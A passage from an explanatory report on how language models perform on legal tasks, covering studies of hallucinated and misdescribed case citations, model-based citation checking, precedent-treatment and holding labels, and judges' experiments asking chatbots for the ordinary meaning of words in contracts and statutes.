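GPT-4 did about as well as chance at identifying whether an appeal court had affirmed or reversed. The first row exaggerates the gap between courts because the citation reveals the level of the court, and there is only one Supreme Court to name but 13 federal courts of appeals and 94 trial courts. The other rows do not have that problem, and GPT-4 still did worse on cases from below the Supreme Court. It also did worse on obscure Supreme Court cases than on famous ones. Most people's disputes never reach the Supreme Court, so the models did worst on the decisions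 that many litigants would need.

The error figures for holdings are minimums because the researchers asked for each holding twice and counted an error only when the two answers contradicted each other. If a model gave the same wrong holding both times, they did not count it as an error.

Dahl and colleagues also built false premises into some questions. When they asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, GPT-4 accepted the premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeal court cases. When they asked what year a case had been overruled, although no court had overruled it, GPT-4 accepted the premise 53% of the time. Llama 2 almost never accepted either premise, but often only because it denied that the real judge or case existed.

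The models also tended to answer yes when asked whether a case was real, even if it was not, so a lawyer would have learned very little by asking one to confirm its own citation.

### Research tools attached to a legal database

Legal publishers offered retrieval as a remedy, since a model that first searches a database of real cases relies less on memory. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested three such products between March and May 2024, using 202 legal questions they had publicly registered in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims.

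| Product | Accurate | Incomplete or refused | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | About 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer of the questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy. With retrieval, the usual error became linking to a real case and misdescribing it. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. U.S.* In another answer, it presented a statement by the defendant, the company behind the online game *Second Life*, as the court's position. A trained reader of *Hale* has to avoid the same mistake with Mr Pell's argument.

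Lexis+ AI was asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it named a real case by another judge. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was defensible only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues argue that misdescribing a real case may be more dangerous than inventing one, because a reader has to open and understand the source to notice the error.

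False premises caused less trouble than in the earlier study. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and a newer version of GPT-4 often corrected them, though this part of the test had only 22 questions.

The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so a firm's everyday queries would not necessarily go wrong a third of the time. Grading legal answers also involves judgement. A fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

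The products have changed since the study, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the researchers finished testing the old one. People still quote the 17–33% range as though it were current. The North Carolina court relied on the study in May 2026, and *Commit or Abstain?* repeated the study's figures in October. That paper also mentions an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote some filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The case shows that people still skip the check, but it doesn't show how often the current tool is wrong.

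### What has improved

Newer models invent far fewer case citations than the earliest ones, although progress has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 case citations in the results. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations, and the best GPT-4o model, from 2024, invented 1.23%. The rate rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model that newer ones have since replaced.

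Small error rates matter because a brief contains many citations. If 1.23% of citations are invented, a brief with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation. At 6.57%, the chance is about 74%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice errors may cluster in a few bad documents. Newer models also cited more cases per document than GPT-3.5, and less famous ones, so each document took longer to check.

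Language models invent almost no citations when they use a search tool. *NitiBench+* (November 2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai statutes. Even from memory, the best models almost never cited a section that did not exist. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models and two open models from DeepSeek invented almost no sections or none. Small models that seldom or never used the tool still invented up to 24% of the sections they cited. Courts therefore have reason to check whether a product searched before it answered, as well as whether it can search.

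The Thai results cover statutes, which are fewer and easier to list than judgments. Both studies also counted a citation as an error only if it failed a lookup, so a model that cited real cases for the opposite of what they held would have had a perfect score.

### Using a model to check citations

Since a lookup cannot catch misdescribed cases, some researchers have tested whether a model can. Verma altered some of the genuine citations in a set drawn from US court opinions and briefs. The easiest alterations pointed to an unrelated case, while the hardest kept the same case and changed only the page number. The model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the claim.

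The 14 model set-ups caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. When they missed an error, it was usually because they treated a page on the right topic as support. A model with this weakness would probably also accept the claim that *Hale* made negligence clauses unfair, since paragraph 7 is about that subject.

A wrong page number is often less serious than a wrong claim, because the case may support the point a few pages away. Some of the pages altered for the test may also have supported the point. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample of 23 citations from each collection agreed with the intended labels 84–88% of the time. Flaws in the test therefore account for some of the models' apparent errors, but not enough to explain why the weakest missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages in court opinions.

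Models that caught more errors also tended to raise more false alarms. Suppose a brief has 50 sound citations and 5 that point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would catch about four of the five errors and wrongly flag about seven sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about three errors and wrongly flag about three sound citations. Telling the models to check that the cited page itself supported the claim helped them catch more errors but also increased false alarms.

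Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a harder task, since it had to find the sources itself, but let it use legal databases and search in several rounds. It caught 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misdescribed cases and 53% of wrong page numbers. Overall, it found 84% of the errors, with an F1 score of 0.55. Together these imply a precision of about 0.41, so roughly three in five of its warnings were false. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. That share should be much lower in a careful lawyer's brief, so false alarms would make up even more of the warnings.

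A checker with these error rates can help readers decide which citations to open first, but they still need to read the ones it passes. The same system also found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had filed in state supreme courts before language models were in use.

Some of the system's failures occurred because it could not get the judgments or page numbers it needed. People who represent themselves often have the same problem. They can look up many American cases for free on CourtListener, a public database run by a non-profit, but without a commercial subscription they may be unable to open the page that the opposing lawyer has cited.

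## Labelling holdings, precedents and other legal concepts

A reader who finds the right case still has to describe it in the right legal terms. Many of these terms are also everyday words, and replacing one with a near-synonym can reverse the advice based on the case.

### Words with legal consequences

Suppose a later judge in Westmark writes, "The clause in *Hale* did not mention negligence. This one does, so *Hale* does not help the customer." The judge has distinguished *Hale v Dunmore Storage*, which means declining to apply it because of a legally relevant difference between the cases. *Hale* still binds trial judges in cases like Ms Hale's. A summary stating that the judge "rejected" *Hale* would wrongly suggest that it no longer binds them.

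| Legal term | Meaning | Easily confused with | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguished | A later court found a relevant difference and did not apply the precedent, which remains law | "Rejected" | A lawyer drops a precedent that still binds the court |
| Overruled | A later court declared that the precedent is no longer binding | "Criticised" | A lawyer relies on a rule that no longer exists |
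| Reversed | An appeal court changed the result of the same case | "Overruled" | A reader thinks an older precedent has gone |
| Appeal dismissed | The appeal failed, so the lower court's order stands | "Case dismissed" | A customer who won at trial believes she has lost |
| Void | The contract never had legal effect | "Voidable" (valid until set aside) | A customer ignores a voidable contract that still binds her |

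The label "dismissed" can be wrong even when the word appears in the judgment. "Dismiss" appears twice in *Hale*, once for the trial judge's order and once in Judge Orr's dissent, but the Court of Appeal allowed the appeal. A correct label can also be incomplete. An American court that dismisses a claim "without prejudice" usually leaves the claimant free to bring it again, while a dismissal "with prejudice" ends the claim.

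Other labels do not appear in the text. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that courts do not mark which parts of a judgment are binding and which are dicta. A lawyer who mistook the remark about fairness in *Hale* for a holding might tell a customer that no company can exclude liability for negligence, and the customer could spend money on a claim that no binding decision supports. If the lawyer mistook Mr Pell's argument for the court's view, a customer with a good claim might never bring it.

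Distinguishing a case also takes more than counting similarities. Two storage contracts could match in every respect except that one mentions negligence, and that difference could decide the case.

### A test of precedent treatment

Lawyers call the way a later court handles an earlier case its "treatment" of the precedent. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), first presented at a workshop in 2025, tested how well four models label this treatment. For each of 239 pairs of American cases, the models had to choose a label for how the later case treated the earlier one it cited.

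The pairs came from a 2018 audit of commercial citators by Paul Hellyer, a law librarian who read the later opinions and recorded which labels were acceptable. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis*, the audit began with 73 decisions that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit published in January 1984, so the earlier cases all come from one court in one month.

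Demir and Canbaz excluded the pairs that Hellyer had marked as ambiguous, which made the test easier than real research. They also dropped 90 pairs because they could not get the later opinion from CourtListener. For 46 of the remaining pairs, they accepted more than one label as correct.

The fine scheme has 17 labels, modelled on the wording of citators, and the broad scheme merges those into five. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash did on the broad scheme. Some pairs have two labels, so the counts add up to more than 239.

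| Broad label | Count | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated (such as overruled or reversed) | 30 | 0.840 | 0.700 |
| Criticised or questioned | 49 | 0.794 | 0.551 |
| Limited or distinguished | 156 | 0.947 | 0.795 |
| Conflict noted (courts disagree on the point) | 16 | 0.353 | 0.750 |
| Neutral citation | 10 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model on the broad scheme, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini was the most accurate on the fine one, at 67.7%. Both models date from 2025 and have successors.

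As a baseline for these scores, a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65%, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 pairs. Qwen3 30B scored only 53.5% when its prompt included three worked examples. The baseline program would have missed all 30 invalidated precedents, whereas Gemini found 21. Gemini's nine misses matter more than most of its other errors, because a lawyer who trusted its labels could have relied on cases that were no longer good law.

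On the fine scheme, GPT-5-mini never correctly predicted five of the labels that occurred in its test: "reversed by", "questioned by", "abrogation recognized by", "disapproved as stated in" and "limitation of holding recognized by". ("Abrogation" means abolishing a rule, for example by statute.) These labels had only 17 examples in total, and two had one each, so the zeros are weak evidence. But GPT-5-mini also found only 4 of the 36 "criticized by" labels, and only 2 of the 6 cases in which the later court itself overruled the earlier decision. It did better when the later court reported an earlier overruling, finding 13 of 18.

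Some of the errors would do a lawyer little harm. For example, one court refused to follow the rule in *In re Matthews*, writing that it had "unintended and inequitable results". The reference label was "not followed", which belongs to the "limited or distinguished" group, but the model answered "criticised or questioned". Demir and Canbaz accept that both labels are defensible.

The error over *Kail v. Heckler* is more serious. The later court treated *Kail* neutrally and rejected only a claimant's overly broad reading of it, but the model labelled the decision as narrowing *Kail* itself. A lawyer who accepted that label would think the precedent weaker than it is.

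The scores may also leave out much of the work of reading an opinion. Demir and Canbaz describe giving the models only the paragraphs in which the later court discusses the earlier case, but in their limitations section they describe giving them the full opinion. If the models saw only those paragraphs, they didn't have to find the relevant passage themselves. Finding it can be hard, since the decisive words in some of the opinions were in a footnote.

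### Weighing errors by severity

Accuracy treats every wrong label alike, but mistaking an overruled case for a neutral citation is much worse than confusing "criticised" with "questioned". Demir and Canbaz therefore gave the broad labels severity scores: 5 for invalidated, 4 for criticised or questioned, 3 for limited or distinguished, 2 for conflict noted and 1 for neutral. Their Average Severity Error is the average distance between the predicted and true scores. For *n* citations, it can be written as:

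Average Severity Error = (|predicted₁ − true₁| + … + |predictedₙ − trueₙ|) ÷ *n*

Suppose two models each label ten citations on a scale where neutral is 1, criticised is 4 and overruled is 5, and each gets nine right. The first model labels an overruled case as neutral, an error of |1 − 5| = 4, so its average error is 0.4. The second labels the same case as criticised, an error of |4 − 5| = 1, so its average error is 0.1. Both are 90% accurate, but a lawyer is more likely to look further into a case labelled criticised than one labelled neutral.

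Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average on the broad scheme, at 0.393. The other three models scored between 0.51 and 0.71, depending on the prompt.

The measure favours answers in the middle of the scale, since "limited or distinguished" can never be more than two steps wrong. If each answer is compared with the nearest acceptable label, a program that always gave that middle label would average between 0.42 and 0.52, about as good as or better than three of the four models. It would still miss every overruled case. The measure also penalises labelling a sound case as overruled as heavily as the opposite mistake, although the first often means only that someone has to read the later decision. Anyone choosing a tool should therefore also ask for its recall on invalidated precedents.

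### How often citators err

Lawyers already rely on citators whose labels come from human editors, so a model's errors should be compared with those editors' errors. Hellyer examined 357 citations that at least one of three citators (Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite) had marked as negative. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative citations, and BCite missed or mislabelled more than two-thirds.

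The three services agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357, as Kristina Niedringhaus notes in a 2019 review of the audit for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Even the most serious labels were unreliable. The US Supreme Court had later overruled four cases in the sample, and every service mislabelled at least one of them, with one service mislabelling three.

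A model's 79% accuracy and a citator's one-third miss rate come from different tasks, so they do not show that the model is better. A citator has to find the later decisions among everything that courts publish, and many of the errors Hellyer counted were decisions that a service had not flagged at all. Demir and Canbaz gave the models each pair and left out the ambiguous ones. Hellyer's audit is also eight years old and covers only citations that at least one service had flagged, so it could not count negative treatment that all three missed.

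A correct flag can also mislead. Vanderbilt University's library guide warns that a later court may have treated a case negatively on an issue other than the one a lawyer is citing it for. If Westmark's Supreme Court overruled *Hale* only on how to assess damages, *Hale*'s rule about negligence clauses would survive, but a citator might show the same red flag.

### Finding what a long opinion overruled

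In an early *LegalBench* (2023) test, a model only has to identify whether a short excerpt overrules an earlier decision. A lawyer also has to find the passage and work out which decision it overrules. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* by giving five models the full text of 236 US Supreme Court opinions, each of which expressly overruled at least one case. The median opinion was about 17,600 words long.

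When asked which case or cases an opinion had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was fully correct 73.3% of the time and GPT-5 71.2%. Some answers were incomplete. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two cases, but a model named only one. Other answers named a case that the opinion only mentioned. One model answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925.

Accuracy was much lower on the oldest opinions. GPT-5 was right for 82.5% of the opinions from 1954 onwards but only 35.3% of those from before 1882, though there were just 17 of these. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older legal language and citation styles are less familiar to models. A court that relies on old authority should not assume that a model's score on modern cases applies to older ones.

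The researchers then named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other. The right answer was always yes. GPT-5 answered "no" 55 times and "unknown" three times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. A wrong "no" is more dangerous than "unknown", because a reader who trusts it will stop looking. But a tool that answers "unknown" for more than half of overruled cases saves little work. None of these questions paired a later case with a precedent it had left standing, so the figures measure only missed overrulings.

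### Sorting sentences by function

Models look much more reliable when they label the parts of a single opinion. *LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) used Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, to sort 2.9 million sentences from US Supreme Court opinions into facts, issues, rules or holdings, analysis, conclusions and everything else. Two experts then independently labelled 600 of the sentences. The model agreed with the experts 89.2% of the time on average, and the experts agreed with each other 87.3% of the time.

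Labelling a sentence's role in a judgment is easier than labelling how a court treated a precedent, because the sentence often contains the evidence for its own label. For example, "The question is whether the clause protects the company" plainly states an issue. But to decide whether a later court overruled *Hale*, a reader has to work out which case a passage is about, which point it concerns, whose view it gives and how far the court went.

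*LAMUS* also does not test one of the hardest distinctions, between holdings and dicta, because it gives rules, statutes and holdings a single label that covers almost any reference to them. A model could therefore mistake dicta for a holding and still be marked correct. The researchers drew 100 sentences from each of the six categories the model had assigned, so the 89% figure shows how often its labels were right, but not how many holdings it put in the wrong category.

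Scores were lower when Wang and colleagues compared smaller models' labels with human labels on a separate set of Texas criminal judgments. The best model given only instructions reached 75.9%, and the best one with extra training reached 85.3%. Always answering "fact" would have scored about 62%. LegalBERT, a small model the researchers trained for the task, found only 32% of the sentences about rules, laws or holdings.

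The human labels also had errors. Wang and colleagues estimate that 785 of the 4,042 labels in the Texas set, or 19.4%, were wrong before they corrected the set. When they used GPT-4 to look for mistakes, it flagged 1,058 sentences, but reviewers confirmed only 273 of those as errors, about a third of the estimated 785.

The outcome of a case can be even easier to extract. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), a model identified who had won custody of a child on appeal with F1 scores between 0.90 and 0.97, compared with 0.91 and 0.93 for the human annotators. Custody disputes have only a few possible outcomes, whereas a holding can be any point of law, stated broadly or narrowly.

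### Recognising a holding

American judges often follow a citation with a short note in brackets that gives the cited case's holding. Each of the 5,314 questions in the CaseHOLD test leaves out this note, and a model must choose it from five options. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested eight models, and GPT-4o did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.744. When Arvin replaced the names and citations of the cases with invented ones, GPT-4o's score fell only to 0.728, so it was probably not just recalling the cases.

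When all eight models chose the same answer, it was right 92.1% of the time. When they split between two answers, their accuracy fell to 58.0%. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign that a person should check the answer.

Newer models score higher on the same questions. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 88.2% correctly in October 2026. But every question in the original test includes the right answer, while a real search may not find it. The researcher therefore replaced the correct holding in 1,670 questions with a similar one from another case and added the option "none" to every question. Gemini still chose a wrong holding in 37.8% of the altered questions, and the other five text-generating models did so in 62% to 86%. Most were low-cost models, and those with a reasoning setting used the lowest level other than off, so more capable models or higher reasoning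 settings may do better.

Choosing a holding is also easier than extracting one, because a judge has already written the correct option. The model sees a passage from the later opinion, not the cited case. High scores on CaseHOLD therefore do not show that a model could read all nine paragraphs of *Hale* and state what the court decided.

### A labelling procedure

Whoever sets the task should first write down what each label means and how it differs from the label closest to it in meaning. For example, the instructions in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) distinguish a court's conclusion on a question from the order that carries out its decision. In *Hale*, the conclusion is paragraph 6 and the order is paragraph 8.

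"Holding" particularly needs a definition, because researchers use it in conflicting ways. For Loyola Law's students, it means the decision on the facts of one case. Liu and colleagues instructed a model to look for a general rule, and to treat a bare statement of the outcome as a sign that a sentence was not a holding. A model that followed one definition perfectly could therefore fail a test based on the other.

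Giving a model written guidelines can work well. *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?* (Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, given such guidelines, labelled sentences that explain legal concepts about as well as trained students did. A few broad labels are a sensible start. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016), a study of citators, found that a service with a fixed hierarchy of terms seemed slightly more accurate.

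Examples in a prompt do not replace definitions, and they can lower accuracy. Adding three examples lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on Demir and Canbaz's fine-grained labelling scheme from 67.7% to 57.6%. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 67.2% with no examples to 53.9% with 100. Some other models improved slightly with a few examples, so it is worth testing a prompt with and without them.

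The model should label one issue at a time, since a court can decide several in one judgment. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, designed a system for Italian tax judgments that writes a separate record for each issue, with the question, outcome, facts, legal references and reasoning. A program then deletes any legal reference that it cannot find in the judgment. For the Westmark judge who distinguished *Hale*, a record might look like this:

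| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Earlier case and point | *Hale*: a clause silent on negligence does not cover it |
| Treatment | Distinguished |
| Whose view | The court's |
| Supporting passage | "The clause in *Hale* did not mention negligence. This one does, so *Hale* does not help the customer." |
| Does the earlier rule survive? | Yes |

The model also needs the options "none of these", for when no label fits, and "unclear", for when the passage does not settle the matter. *Commit or Abstain?* shows that offering such an option does not ensure that a model will use it. When Gemini's answer was accepted only if a second, cheaper model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions. But the share of questions that went to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

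Every label should come with the exact words that support it, which a program can search for in the judgment. Liu and colleagues required a sentence quoted word for word and told the model to return nothing when unsure. Quotations make errors easier to find but do not prevent them. Demir and Canbaz also required a supporting quotation, but the model still misread the passage about *Kail*. A person has to read the passage to see whose view it gives and which case it concerns.

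Rare, severe labels need checking by hand. LexisNexis, which sells Shepard's, reports that 2.6% of the cases in one comparison carried the Shepard's flag for "no longer good law". Suppose 26 of a lawyer's 1,000 precedents are no longer good law. A model that performs as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Demir and Canbaz's test would find about 18 of the 26 and wrongly flag about 19 sound precedents.

A lawyer who read the 37 flagged cases would clear the 19 sound ones but would not find the eight that the model missed, because those would be among the 963 with milder labels. Nobody will check all 963 by hand, but a lawyer can use a citator to look up every precedent that the outcome depends on and read the later decisions that discuss it, even if the model has labelled the precedent "distinguished" or "neutral".

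## Asking a model what the words of a law mean

Some disputes depend on the meaning of an everyday word rather than an earlier decision. In *Hale v Dunmore Storage*, the Court of Appeal reasoned, without asking any customers, that a customer would take "damage by water" to deal with floods. American judges often reason in the same way about contracts and statutes. Unless the text points to a technical sense, they give a word its ordinary meaning, the one English speakers would ordinarily understand. They usually rely on dictionaries and their own feel for the language. Some have also used surveys, or corpus linguistics, which measures how writers use a word in large collections of text. In 2024, a federal appeal judge suggested adding chatbots to these tools.

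### Judge Newsom's two experiments

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) considered whether an insurer had to protect James Snell, a contractor, against a claim over a child's injury on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it. Judge Kevin Newsom looked in several dictionaries and found no single test. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude garden paths, and requiring it to improve a garden's appearance would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement. Photographs of the trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not explain why.

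One of Newsom's clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The definition included paths, fences and water features, and covered practical as well as aesthetic work. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered that it could be. Google's Bard gave a more equivocal answer. The experiment did not affect the result, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law made that statement part of the policy. Newsom described the experiment in a concurring opinion.

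He tried again that September in *United States v. Deleon*, in which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) reviewed the sentence of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. Newsom agreed that precedent required the court to treat pointing the gun as physical restraint, but he thought the precedent was wrong. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash for its ordinary meaning, ten times each. The answers differed in length and examples, but they consistently described tangible force, applied by touch or with an object. Newsom called this a "common core" and argued that a survey of the public would also produce varied answers around a shared meaning.

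All 30 questions used the same words, so the experiment tested random variation but not whether a different wording would change the answer. The definitions were also open to dispute. ChatGPT's first answer mentioned physical force "or some kind of device", and a prosecutor could argue that a gun is a device.

In *Snell*, Newsom described his view as a "pretty firm 'maybe'" and recommended models only as one aid alongside dictionaries. He suspected that asking directly about the trampoline had been a mistake. He also worried that models invent facts, that their training text underrepresents people with little internet access, and that lawyers might try different models or wordings until they got the answer they wanted. But he pointed out that judges can also pick the dictionary definition they prefer, and that they rarely explain their choice. He recommended publishing every question put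 to a model and every answer.

### The argument from training text

Newsom's main reason for consulting models has four steps.

1. A word's ordinary meaning is the way ordinary people use it.
2. Models train on enormous amounts of ordinary writing. Newsom cites an estimate of 400 to 500 billion words for GPT-3.5 Turbo.
3. A model therefore learns how people ordinarily use the word.
4. When someone asks what the word means, the model's answer reflects that usage.

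Many judges accept the first step, but how people use a word can differ from how they understand it in a contract. The online sources Newsom lists for "landscaping" include advertisements and professional websites, whose writers may use the word more broadly than a customer reading an insurance policy would understand it.

The second step is largely true, though the training data lacks offline speech. Outsiders cannot fully check this step, because many developers keep their training data private.

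The third step is weaker, because developers also train most chatbots to follow instructions, and this can change their answers. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked models whether insurance policies covered the losses in 138 scenarios. The basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered that the policy covered the loss in 80 of them. The version trained to follow instructions never gave that answer. Both versions had the same initial training on ordinary text, so the text cannot explain the difference.

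As for the fourth step, a chatbot answers by generating a likely reply, not by looking up and counting uses of "landscaping". Purushothama and colleagues argue that such replies probably draw on what people write *about* words, in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions. That can differ from how people use them. Someone might define landscaping as planting and shaping a garden, yet file the bill for a retaining wall under "landscaping".

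Despite these weaknesses, a model's answers could still match those of ordinary speakers for reasons nobody fully understands, but researchers would have to compare the two to find out.

### Unreliable answers and invalid measurements

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), by the law professors Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, distinguishes two problems with asking models about meaning. The first, the reliability gap, is that small, irrelevant changes can reverse the answer. The second, the epistemic gap, is that even a stable answer may not measure what ordinary speakers understand. The paper compares this to a survey that asks people who buy breakfast cereal how hot the sun's surface is. A large, careful survey might get the same result every time, but it would measure people's beliefs about the sun, not its temperature.

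To test reliability, they repeated experiments by two other law professors, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, whose work Newsom had cited. One concerned a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The wife had filed, withdrawn her petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman had asked an early OpenAI model, davinci-003, which filing counted, and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the next word of its answer. It assigned 94.72% to "second" and 0.68% to "first".

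OpenAI later withdrew that model. In the replacement it recommended, Grimmelmann and colleagues found that "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". The preference also changed with the sentence the model was generating. In "the ___ filing", "first" was twice as likely, but in "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as likely. These probabilities therefore measure only how likely each word is to fill a gap in one particular sentence, not what share of English speakers would choose each filing.

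The researchers also put Newsom's two landscaping questions to GPT-3.5, and this time the answer was that installing a trampoline is not typically landscaping. The model's first answer, a definition of landscaping, becomes part of the input for the second question, so chance wording in the definition can affect the answer about the trampoline. When the definition introduced its examples with "such as" instead of "including" or "for example", the ratio of yes to no answers was about a third higher.

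Looking inside the model does not avoid the problem. Models represent words and phrases as long lists of numbers, and phrases with similar uses tend to have similar lists. Arbel and Hoffman used these lists to study whether "flood" in an insurance policy included man-made floods, a question that reached the courts after Hurricane Katrina. Grimmelmann and colleagues varied two technical choices in the calculation that the original article had not discussed. Of the four combinations, one supported the appeal court, one contradicted it, one was inconclusive and one failed the experiment's own quality check.

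A court could make its results repeatable by fixing the model, wording and settings in advance. But that would only hide the disagreement, because the court would have no reason to think it had chosen the right ones.

### Nine versions of one question

A few striking cases cannot show how often wording matters. Purushothama and colleagues measured this using 138 scenarios that earlier researchers had based on real insurance policies. In one, a car policy covers "car accessories", and a minor accident damages the driver's GPS. About 30 American native speakers, on average, had already judged each scenario.

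The researchers asked 15 models about each scenario in nine formats. Some asked whether the policy covered the driver, with the answers ordered "yes or no" or "no or yes", and another asked whether the policy did *not* cover the driver. Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the driver was covered, or was not covered. The last two offered the readings as options A and B, each in a different order. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a consistent model would reach the same reading each time.

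Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same reading in all nine formats. Rewording "agree that the driver is covered" as "agree that the driver is not covered" shifted the share of scenarios that Llama 70B treated as covered by more than 40 percentage points. Six models gave the same answer to the simplest question in at least 92% of scenarios, whatever the facts.

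GPT-4 was much steadier than that total suggests. It gave the same answer in all nine formats for only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but in at least seven formats for 125 of them. Some formats, such as "Do you disagree that the driver is not covered?", would also confuse a person. But confusing questions explain only part of the inconsistency. When the researchers set aside the four formats that most often produced an answer that differed from the rest, the remaining five still agreed in only 33% of cases.

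GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers, but only in the simplest format. In that format, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation between scenarios in how many people thought the policy applied (R² = 0.60). With the best cutoff between yes and no, the probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The researchers used the human answers to set that cutoff, and a judge with a new case would not have those answers.

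In one scenario, an artist fills her upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people did. The question was how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is plausibly one. Many people may have answered no because paint is not water. If so, GPT-4 answered the question more literally than they did, but its answer was a poor guide to how they read the policy.

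Apart from GPT-4, the researchers chose models with little training beyond ordinary text and instructions, to test the claim that ordinary text is enough. Their results are good evidence against that claim, but weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Purushothama and colleagues also describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in wording, but that its answers still did not correlate well with human ones. Newer models may therefore be giving more consistent answers without giving better evidence of what people take the words to mean.

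### The case for asking models

Judges can also be wrong about what ordinary people understand, so a fair test compares models with judges. Martínez, in a study that Purushothama and colleagues discuss, gave questions from real ordinary-meaning cases to judges, lawyers, laypeople and models. GPT-4 gave the same answer as most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concluded that, under controlled conditions, models can reflect the public's view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues accept that the figures are broadly in line with their own, but say judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

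The disagreement is partly about how a judge would use the answer. If courts guess no better than GPT-4, consulting it need not make them less accurate. But a judge who relies on dictionaries has to explain the choice, and an appeal court can examine that explanation, whereas a bare "yes" from a model comes with no reasoning to examine.

Models also do fairly well on reasonableness, another legal standard that often depends on ordinary people's judgement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 difficult legal questions and found that they generally aligned. Exceptions included a question about immigrant detention, on which a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of comparisons. The models' answers also varied far less than people's.

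That difference weakens Newsom's argument in *Deleon*, because asking a model the same question ten times is not like asking ten people. Thirty similar answers may show only that models resemble one another, and the public could still be deeply divided. A court that saw only those answers could call a word's meaning plain when four people in ten would read it differently.

Critics have also objected that nobody can check a model's reading of a legal text, because there is no known right answer to compare it with. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, responded with a test that has known answers. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and the models 88%. The models also did well on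 more than 100 other contracts.

Further tests suggested that the models were using the contracts, not just guessing what such deals usually contain. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote a contract to favour the opposite outcome, the predictions shifted accordingly, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the contract's specific language. The models were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when it was unusual, which was still better than any human group.

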